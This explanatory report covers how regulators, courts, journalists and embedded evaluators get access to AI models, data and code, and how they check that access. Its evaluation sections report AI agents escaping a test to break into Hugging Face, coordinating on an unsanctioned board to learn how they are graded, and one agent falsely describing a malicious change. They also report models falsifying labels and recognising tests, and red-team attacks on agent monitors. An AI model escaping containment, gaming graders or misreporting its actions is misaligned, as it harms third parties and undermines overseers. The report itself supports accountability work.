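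The cases contradict each other less directly than their outcomes suggest. Loomis wanted a court to set aside a sentence because a score was secret. Pickett asked only to look at evidence before the trial, and the rules on scientific evidence required the prosecution to prove that its method was reliable. An assessor is therefore much more likely to persuade a judge with a specific request, supported by an expert's statement of why tests are not enough and a proposal for keeping the code confidential, than with a general objection to secrecy.

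Civil lawsuits have given outsiders access to the training data of language models. Authors and publishers who sue AI companies over copyright can inspect the data during discovery, the stage when each side in an American lawsuit must produce relevant evidence. In 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors agreed that the authors' lawyers and experts could search its training data in a secure room, on a computer without an internet connection. The lawyers and experts had to sign confidentiality agreements and leave phones and other recording devices outside.

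By November 2024, the *New York Times* and other newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's data on virtual machines that the company had set up. That month they told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased their work on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could not use it to show where their articles had gone into the models. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested. Whoever was at fault, the newspapers' evidence should not have depended on a machine run by OpenAI.

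Discovery can also show how a company got its data. *Bartz v. Anthropic* revealed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Querying a Claude model could not have proved this, because a model may produce details of a book after training on a bought copy, a pirated copy or a long review.

In these inspections, experts answer the question at issue in the lawsuit, usually whether a work was in the training data and how it got there. The inspections don't show why a model gave a particular answer. The confidentiality terms also keep most of what the experts see from everyone else, so another assessor who wants to check a related claim generally has to start again.

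### Citizens and journalists

Freedom of information laws let anyone ask public bodies for records, and campaigners have used them to request algorithms. In Spain, government software called BOSCO decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish foundation that investigates public bodies, asked for its source code in 2018. The authorities refused, and two lower courts upheld the refusal, citing intellectual property and security.

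The Spanish Supreme Court overturned those decisions in September 2025 and ordered the government to provide the code. It held that when a program decides on people's rights, citizens must be able to find out how it works, and that neither the state's copyright nor a general appeal to security justified a refusal.

By then Civio had already worked out from technical documents and test results that BOSCO was rejecting some people who were entitled to the discount, such as certain recipients of widow's pensions. With the code, Civio could find the line responsible and look for errors that the test cases had missed. BOSCO's rules are hand-written, but for a trained model, a judgment granting access only to the code would be much less useful.

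From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, had sent requests to public bodies in several European countries. It eventually obtained the code, the trained model and the training data from Rotterdam, a rare case of outsiders getting all three. It published its findings with the magazine *WIRED* in 2023.

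The code and its documentation showed that the score used 315 inputs, including a person's age, sex, family situation and command of Dutch, and some of caseworkers' subjective impressions. The program recorded whether a caseworker had commented on certain matters but not whether the comment was favourable, so praise and criticism could have the same effect. A reader could learn all this from the code without learning whether being a woman raised or lowered anyone's score.

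With the trained model, the journalists could answer that question by changing one characteristic at a time and watching the score, as the assessor does with the loan form. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score. Because the journalists ran the model themselves, the city could not limit the number of queries or adjust the answers.

The training data described more than 12,000 past investigations and showed which combinations of characteristics occur in real people. Without this data, the journalists might have tested profiles that matched nobody in the city. The data also let them check whether the sample was representative, and for some groups it wasn't. The model had been trained on very few cases from these groups, which would have been hard to discover from the model alone.

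Rotterdam deserves some credit for its openness, but it had already stopped using the model after criticism from its own court of audit. A city still using such a system would have had more to lose. The case is therefore better evidence of what full access makes possible than of how often anyone will get it.

### Public summaries of training data

The AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, so assessors can read it without making a request. The Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers name their main public data sets, describe private data in general terms, and say whether they used customers' data or text generated by other models. For material collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, and smaller companies list fewer. Providers of models that were on the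 market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to provide a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. Developers must also say how they cleaned the data and whether they used synthetic data. xAI sued the state just before AB 2013 took effect, arguing that the law forces developers to give away trade secrets.

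A newspaper could learn from the EU summary that a provider had copied from its website, if the site was large enough to be listed. The summary wouldn't show which articles the provider took. The summaries also don't have to describe what graders rewarded during post-training, or whether the graders saw reasoning traces. Both laws cover generative or general-purpose models, so a lender with an ordinary scoring model doesn't have to publish anything under either.

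### The case for secrecy, and its limits

Providers have good reasons to resist some requests. Cen and Alur group the competing interests into intellectual property, security and privacy, and the auditor's limited resources. A lender that spent years on its model would lose its advantage if a rival could copy the model. Published fraud rules help fraudsters. The loan table contains the incomes and debts of 200,000 people who never agreed to let a stranger read them. Removing their names may not protect them, because a few details such as age, postcode and occupation can identify a person.

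Privacy was also the main objection when the newspapers suing OpenAI asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. A federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce them with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The users had no say in whether their conversations were disclosed.

These are mostly arguments about who should see the material and what they may do with it. A supervisor doesn't compete with the lender, and an expert under a protective order can't publish the fraud rules. *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025) examines the EU's version of restricted access, called qualified transparency, in which oversight bodies get the information but must keep it confidential. Some laws favour companies more. Cen and Alur cite California's consumer privacy law, which requires risk assessments from certain businesses but doesn't require them to reveal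 trade secrets in them.

Confidential access has drawbacks too, because the applicant has to trust an authority's verdict without seeing the evidence, and other experts can't check the review for mistakes. These are strong reasons to publish more when software can lead to people being imprisoned or losing their benefits, especially if taxpayers paid for the software, as they did for BOSCO.

Trade agreements add a less visible barrier to access. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) forbids each government to require access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software from another member country. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, has a similar clause. Supporters want to stop governments from making foreign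 companies hand over their code to enter a market, and perhaps then passing it to local competitors.

The exceptions determine how much this restricts an assessor. The USMCA lets a regulator or court demand code for a specific investigation, inspection, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, with safeguards against disclosure. It therefore allows an order like the one in *Pickett*. A law that made every foreign supplier file its code before selling credit software would be much harder to defend. The CPTPP clause covers only mass-market software and exempts software for critical infrastructure, but it has no equally explicit exception for investigations, so a government would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions. Neither clause expressly mentions training data, and whether weights count as source code is debatable.

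Sometimes the public body that uses a system doesn't have access to its workings either. Houston's school district rated its teachers with scores from a private company, which treated its method as a trade secret. Without the method, the district could not check a score or explain it to a teacher who faced dismissal. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial, and the district later settled. The Dutch passport-photo software was a similar case. A freedom of information request would have failed there because the office had nothing to hand over.

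The AI Act will help with part of this problem. From December 2027, a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system under Annex III must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the system's provider, and the omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. But the supplier owes this duty to the provider, and a city that buys a finished system is usually only a deployer. The city therefore has to negotiate access for itself and its auditors before it signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale.

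The table sets out what each kind of assessor can obtain, as the law stands in December 2026.

| Who asks | What they can get | Conditions | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance authority | Documents and data sets; source code | Need for the task; for code, a reasoned request and the two conditions | Duties for Annex III systems start in December 2027; no express right to weights |
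| Equality body or similar | Documents held under the AI Act; a technical test | Need for its mandate; request through the market surveillance authority | No right to code under Article 77 |
| Notified body | Data sets; trained model and parameters | For the model, exhaustion of all other reasonable means | Does not assess credit scoring |
| European Commission, for general-purpose models | Code, weights, infrastructure, up to employee-level access | Insufficient documents, or a systemic risk | Does not cover the lender's scoring model |
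| Vetted researcher | Data from very large platforms | Independence, data security, research on systemic risks | Platform can object over security or trade secrets |
| Person affected, in the EU | An explanation | Under the GDPR, a purely automated decision; under Article 86, a high-risk system | No means of checking it; Article 86 has little effect before December 2027 |
| Criminal defendant, in New Jersey | Source code | The four factors in *Pickett* | Protective order; other states may differ |
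| Party to a US copyright case | Training data, internal records | Relevance to the claim | Secure rooms or machines; confidentiality |
| Citizen or journalist | Whatever the public body holds and the law doesn't exempt | A freedom of information request, often followed by a lawsuit | Does not reach private lenders; years of delay |
| Anyone | Summaries of training data | None | General-purpose or generative models only; no individual records |

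## When AI companies grant access by agreement

Unless a regulator or a court intervenes, outside evaluators of a leading language model see only what its developer agrees to show them. The developer decides whom to invite, then negotiates what they may examine and publish. Until early 2026, under most of these agreements, evaluators had a few days to query a nearly finished model. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, an arrangement called embedded evaluation.

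### A few days with a nearly finished model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveys published evaluation reports for the access companies gave evaluators. Evaluators could often only send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the reasoning trace, and they had days rather than weeks. Companies told them little about the model, and evaluators often couldn't verify what they were told. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

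Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarises its pre-release tests of models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. In September 2026, Apollo had access to a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days and could read its reasoning traces on two of those days. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Given this and the short access period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

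Astra's written suspicions that it was being tested could not alone explain the improvement. If it suspected a test in half of the runs and behaved well in all of those, its rate of bad behaviour in the other half would be 0.34%, still about a hundredth of its predecessor's. The greater worry is that a model may recognise a test without saying so in its text. Results from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders suggest that Claude sometimes does this. An evaluator who sees only text can't measure how often it happens.

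Some agreements have gone beyond query access. For METR's review of a pilot risk report in October 2025, Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a report from February 2026, drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. In March 2026, according to METR's list of its work, a METR employee completed three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But each exercise covered a particular report or system and gave METR no standing access.

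### Three levels of access

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code allows three standards for what is appropriate but does not specify what any of them requires in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each standard.

| Level | Standard in the code | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
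|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Best practice" | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | "The state of the art" | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | "More innovative" | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Black-box access can include more than a customer gets. A company may show evaluators the model's reasoning traces, switch off its safety filters, or provide a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. This helps evaluators tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Grey-box and white-box access have the same meanings as in Casper and colleagues' work, and grey-box access can include some hidden activations as well as the probabilities of possible outputs.

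Seeing probabilities can save a lot of time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer to a question 1% of the time. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing that answer, while one who can read its probability sees the risk after a single query.

The information can cover training data, the company's own test results, its safeguards, and how it deploys the model. Charnock and colleagues treat testing time as a third aspect of access, ranging from none before release to more than 20 business days. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in them and run them again. This should reduce both false alarms and missed dangers.

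The levels are a convenient shorthand for contracts, but each higher level gives both more access to the model and more information about it, and someone checking an explanation may need much more of one than the other. For example, finding out whether a grader read the reasoning traces requires training records but not the weights. An auditor can cut a trace short to test its effect with grey-box access alone.

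All three levels also describe the evaluation of a particular model, but some problems arise long before that model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this its main argument for letting evaluators in earlier. Companies use new models internally, often long before release, and a misaligned model could act against the company or tamper with its successor during that time. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors all internal use and how it responds to an alarm. Apollo's leading example is an incident in July 2026 that no test of a final version could have caught.

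### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

That July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, language models that act by using software tools, could exploit security flaws. Some of them escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI allowed METR to investigate, and METR published its findings in August.

METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning traces, suggested that their main motive was to learn how the test was scored. The agents had found a way to produce the answers, but expected a grader to penalize them for using an unintended method. An outsider who knew only that AI agents had broken into another company during a test would probably have guessed that they wanted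 the answers.

The transcripts also showed that one agent had given a false account of its actions. It used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private project on Hugging Face, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. Anyone who saw only that description could have been misled about the change.

OpenAI's restrictions left important questions unanswered. METR could study only the activity from 7 to 13 July, although that activity had started earlier and continued afterwards. METR could answer only seven agreed questions, which did not include how the behaviour had arisen or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also redact the report.

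METR could not query the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, which was the most serious limit on judging the agents' motives. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR could read what the agents had written but couldn't, for example, rerun them with published scoring rules to see whether the attack still happened. Its account of their motive is based on reasoning traces, which can omit what drove a decision.

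Time was also short. OpenAI had planned for METR to spend two days on its premises, though it invited METR back twice to fill gaps in the data. METR used tokens worth about $400,000 at customer prices, which OpenAI paid for. It left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the incident. When an AI agent summarised the transcript with the malicious change, it did not make clear to METR that the change was deceptive. METR had another agent review the episode, and that agent suggested that the first summary might have overstated the problem. METR found no evidence that either agent had misled it on purpose.

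Even so, the public learned far more about why the agents acted as they did than it could have from any number of queries to OpenAI's released models.

### Pledges and contracts

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

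Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published at the end of that month, warns that such schemes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it:

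- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests find no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detected.

This design is sensible because a company that commits to a definite statement can be shown to be wrong. A refusal letter is useful to an assessor for the same reason. The fourth claim is also directly relevant to explanations, because a developer can't honestly make it unless its model's traces reveal at least this kind of reasoning.

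Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace, and could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

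METR published two reports on 5 November that show how much redaction can matter. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its broadest conclusions, disclose that redactions had been made, and describe which important evidence it couldn't discuss.

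A company with the right to remove material from an audit report hardly needs a veto. If the lender admitted auditors on the same terms, they could report that its refusal letters were unreliable, but the lender could remove the table showing that a change of postcode reversed 2% of its decisions. A refused applicant would know not to trust the letter but would have no evidence to contest the refusal.

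OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the programme, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of its terms. Apollo is to test its four claims. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to review how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers so they can make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and unlike the other three assessments, its main audience is the company.

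| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and records | Internal tools and systems, almost as the company's risk team uses them | Relevant training data and test results; records of interventions in training; monitoring systems | Samples from one training run and its tests; monitoring records | Selected alignment tests; many transcripts; safety documents |
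| Models | Through the same internal systems | Selected released and unreleased models, including versions saved during training | Versions saved during that run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning traces |
| Staff | Role includes speaking directly to employees | Pre-approved employees; others only after involving OpenAI | Discussions where the assessment needs them | No interviews in the published terms |
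| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Two assessments planned | Six weeks from early December |
| Who sets the scope | Anthropic's pledge defines the role | Agreed claims, with the extent of access in dispute | OpenAI and METR agree on the run; METR sets priorities within it | Agreed in advance; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redaction and delay | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay | As for Apollo | As for Apollo; no published results on internal-only models |

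OpenAI includes source code among the resources it may provide, depending on the assessment, but the more specific lists for Apollo, METR and Transluce don't mention it. Source code could matter for checking reasoning traces, because the training code determines what a grader receives.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed public account of such a contract. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each staff member. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report.

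Transluce is barred from publishing results about internal-only models. This leaves a large gap, because Apollo argues for embedding partly because of what models do inside a company before release. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, though it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### What employees may tell an evaluator

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a related complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee with a serious concern may therefore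 decide not to contact Apollo, especially after OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet. It said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a grader read the model's reasoning traces for a week. Apollo could look for this in the training records, if it has access to them, or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said.

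Under this agreement, a staff member's answer that no record can confirm stays private unless the company it concerns agrees to release it. Checking what staff say is good practice, since they can be mistaken, but a careful auditor would normally decide for itself when the evidence was strong enough to publish.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen of OpenAI called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He said the company was disappointed at what he described as an attempt to influence decisions while discussions continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo, arguing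 in a memo that the access fell short of the announcement and was too narrow to assess the agreed claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. The talks were still going on as of 5 December.

The published terms give each side some support. OpenAI had described a two-stage assessment, so a narrow start doesn't prove that the whole assessment will be narrow. But for the first stage alone, it had promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Access to only one part of one model's training is hard to reconcile with that list, even if "selected" lets OpenAI choose the models.

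The difference determines what Apollo can conclude. If it finds that one stage of training rewarded subversion, it has refuted the claim that training did not. If it finds no such reward in that stage, the claim remains open for every other stage, and the claims about testing and internal use remain almost entirely untested. A review with a narrow scope could easily miss a problem. OpenAI accidentally graded reasoning traces in only part of the training of certain models, so an evaluator who had seen a different part would not have found the error.

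### Whether access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states an objection to embedded evaluation in its title. METR's experience at Anthropic supports this objection. Six evaluators had an employee's access, but METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers shared its uncertainty.

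Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. At OpenAI in July, METR had extensive records but could not repeat the main agents' behaviour under other conditions. METR would probably have learned more about why the agents acted as they did from a repeatable test than from many more transcripts.

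None of this justifies giving evaluators less access. They can misread training records, but without those records they can only guess what a grader saw. The objection is a good reason to judge these programmes by the claims they confirm or refute rather than by the number of people given access.

### Evaluators who depend on the company

Gyges argues that METR is too small and not independent enough to restrain Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties that close would have to refuse the audit.

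Payment is a smaller problem for METR than for some other evaluators. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for these assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for research and engineering. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic admits pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria, which say that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess.

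The evaluators' conduct so far answers part of the criticism, because it suggests they do not say whatever their hosts want. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and disclosed how much had been redacted. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and later criticised OpenAI at the risk of losing its place inside the company.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Apollo could complain about its scope but could not expand it. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, but every arrangement in the table above depends on the company's continued consent. An evaluator who wants to be invited back also has a reason to avoid some disputes with the company, even if nobody mentions it.

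### Secrecy and security

Anthropic says it does not publish everything that bears on its safety work because malicious actors could use some of it and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Grey-box access can also reveal secrets unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues cite research that worked out details of a model's size and architecture from just the probabilities it returned. They add that evaluators who work for several companies may inadvertently carry know-how from one to another.

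Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information, but an organisation that holds secrets from several AI companies will attract more capable attackers.

Charnock and colleagues believe that companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use. They suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them, and software that lets evaluators analyse a model without copying its weights. These measures take staff time, which is another of the companies' objections, but common standards and a dedicated contact person would reduce the burden.

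Logging can reveal an evaluator's test questions to the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluator may need to keep these secret. The European Commission can have logging switched off for this reason, but an evaluator who works by agreement has to negotiate for that with the developer.

Apollo Research has another answer to the objection about secrecy. An independent party can review the sensitive material and report only its conclusion. That justifies showing evaluators more than the public sees, but not limiting them to one part of one model's training, since nothing they see has to appear in the report.

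## Confirming that the material is genuine, and reporting what was not checked

Readers who see only an assessor's conclusion have to trust that the assessor examined the right material. If the lender handed over last year's model, or a copy of its program without the deduction for certain districts, even a careful assessor would reach the wrong conclusion about the refusal letter. This can happen by accident, because a lender that retrains its model every month accumulates many nearly identical files, and an employee may send the assessor the newest one instead of the one used to refuse the applicant.

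### Checking the files against the system in use

The easiest check is to compare file fingerprints. A program called a hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, the fingerprint, which changes completely if even one digit in the file changes. If the lender logs the fingerprints of its model, code and settings with every decision, the assessor can recalculate them from the files received and compare the two sets in seconds. A match shows that the assessor has the file named in the log, but not that the lender's server ran that file. A lender that can rewrite its log can also rewrite the fingerprints, so they are much stronger evidence if the lender lodged them with a regulator before anyone complained.

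The assessor should next replay logged decisions, choosing the cases and comparing exact scores, because different models often reach the same decision. Two of the models that Bordt and colleagues trained agreed on 94% of cases. At that rate, 50 randomly chosen decisions would all match about 4.5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). Scores with several decimal places seldom match by chance. The most useful cases are those with a record outside the lender's control, such as refusal letters that applicants have kept.

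Rebuilding takes longer. The assessor can compile the source code and compare the result with the program on the lender's servers, or retrain the model on the loan table. Retraining is unlikely to give identical weights, even with the same data and settings. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, attribute this to noise in the hardware, and use a measure that allows for it. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The assessor starts from one checkpoint, *W*₁, repeats the training up to the next, *W*₂, and obtains slightly different weights, *V*. The reproduction error is

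‖*V* − *W*₂‖ / ½(‖*V* − *W*₁‖ + ‖*W*₂ − *W*₁‖)

The error is the distance between the assessor's result and the provider's, divided by the average distance the weights moved in the two runs. An error near 0 supports the provider's account. An error of 1 means the two results are as far from each other as they are, on average, from the starting point, so the provider probably did something other than what it described.

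These checks all concern past decisions. To find out what the lender uses today, the assessor has to spot-check the live system by applying as an ordinary customer and comparing its answers with the copy's. For the lender's small model, this is the most expensive check. The assessor needs believable applicants and has to keep sending them, because the lender could change a setting the day after the last test. For a large language model, spot checks cost far less than retraining.

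With a language model, the assessor again has to compare how often each answer occurs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from single-token answers, which works because models asked for a random number give some numbers more often than others. It also cites earlier research in which a third of the tested services offering Llama, a family of open models, deviated from the published weights. Mismatches are therefore common, but they don't prove that a provider swapped the model. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that such tests compare the service with the claimed model in a single configuration, so an honest provider that changes its deployment can appear to have substituted another model. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), outside auditors usually see only what customers see, so they can't easily tell a new setting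 from a new model. They should treat a mismatch as a reason to ask for the deployment records.

### Inspecting without taking copies

Most of these checks need the real files, which the lender may not allow off its premises. Assessors could instead examine everything in a secure room at the provider's site, without taking any of it away. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries. Brundage and colleagues say that secure environments should also keep the provider from watching the tests, so the assessor should agree in advance who can read the room's computer logs.

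Another solution is a restricted interface to the provider's servers, but deciding what it may return is hard. Casper and colleagues note that revealing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be a serious risk, but that someone might be able to reconstruct the model from the products of weights and activations. A ban on sharing weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to protect the model. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate.

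Casper and colleagues also describe a method using mock data. The lender could give the assessor a mock model and an invented loan table with the same columns as the real one. The assessor would write a program to compare default rates in different districts among borrowers with similar incomes, and debug it on the invented table. The lender would then run the finished program on the 200,000 real loans and return a page of averages, so the assessor would never see any individual borrower's debts.

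This protects borrowers well, but the assessor finds only what the program was written to detect. Nobody would think to include the rounded incomes of defaulted borrowers in an invented table, for example. The assessor also has to trust the lender to run the program unaltered on the real records. Protected hardware can reduce the need for this trust. Brundage and colleagues mention trials of such a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, though only on small models not in commercial use.

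### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

With cryptography, an auditor can check some calculations without seeing the material. The lender first publishes a commitment, which is a short string calculated from the model's weights and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the lender cannot find other weights that produce the same string. The lender has therefore fixed its model before it knows who will apply or complain.

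With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender can then convince someone else that a calculation with the committed weights gave a particular result, without revealing anything more about the weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea behind a common type. The software expresses the calculation as polynomials, which are sums of powers such as 3*x*² + 2*x*, and the lender commits to these too. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points. If the check uses one random point out of 10⁷⁶, a false calculation has at most a 1 in 10⁷⁰ chance of passing.

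Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply this to explanations, with a bank that refuses a loan as their example. Their system produces a LIME explanation in five steps:

1. The bank commits to the model's weights. It also commits to the settings for LIME or publishes them. The structure of the network is public.
2. The applicant sends the form and a random number.
3. The bank adds its own random number, to which it committed earlier, and uses the sum to generate the altered copies of the form that LIME needs. Neither side can choose these copies.
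4. The bank runs the model on all the copies, fits LIME's simple formula, and returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
5. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

Proving every step of the search for the best formula would be slow, so the bank instead proves that its formula is close to the best possible one. A variant that starts from a nearby case with the opposite decision gives explanations that are at least as faithful, but the proof takes nearly five minutes instead of just over one.

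The system prevents the bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or trying different settings until it gets an explanation it likes. It could also have exposed the lender's deduction for certain districts. The model had given the applicant 625 points, so the proof would have come with an approval, even though the lender had refused the applicant.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot detect a model trained to make biased decisions while producing innocuous explanations. A valid proof also doesn't show that the explanation method suits the question. If a lender committed in advance to SHAP with only the applicant's neighbours as reference data, it could give every applicant a valid proof that the postcode contributed nothing. The commitment at least makes the method public, so an expert can criticise it without seeing the model.

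### Proving where a model came from

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extend the idea to training with a system called ZKAudit. The provider commits to every training record and orders the records using public random numbers. It then proves each step of training and commits to the final weights. Afterwards, an assessor can send an audit question as a program that runs on the data and weights, and the provider returns the answer with a proof. The lender could prove how many past applicants would have received a different decision with another postcode, and reveal only that number.

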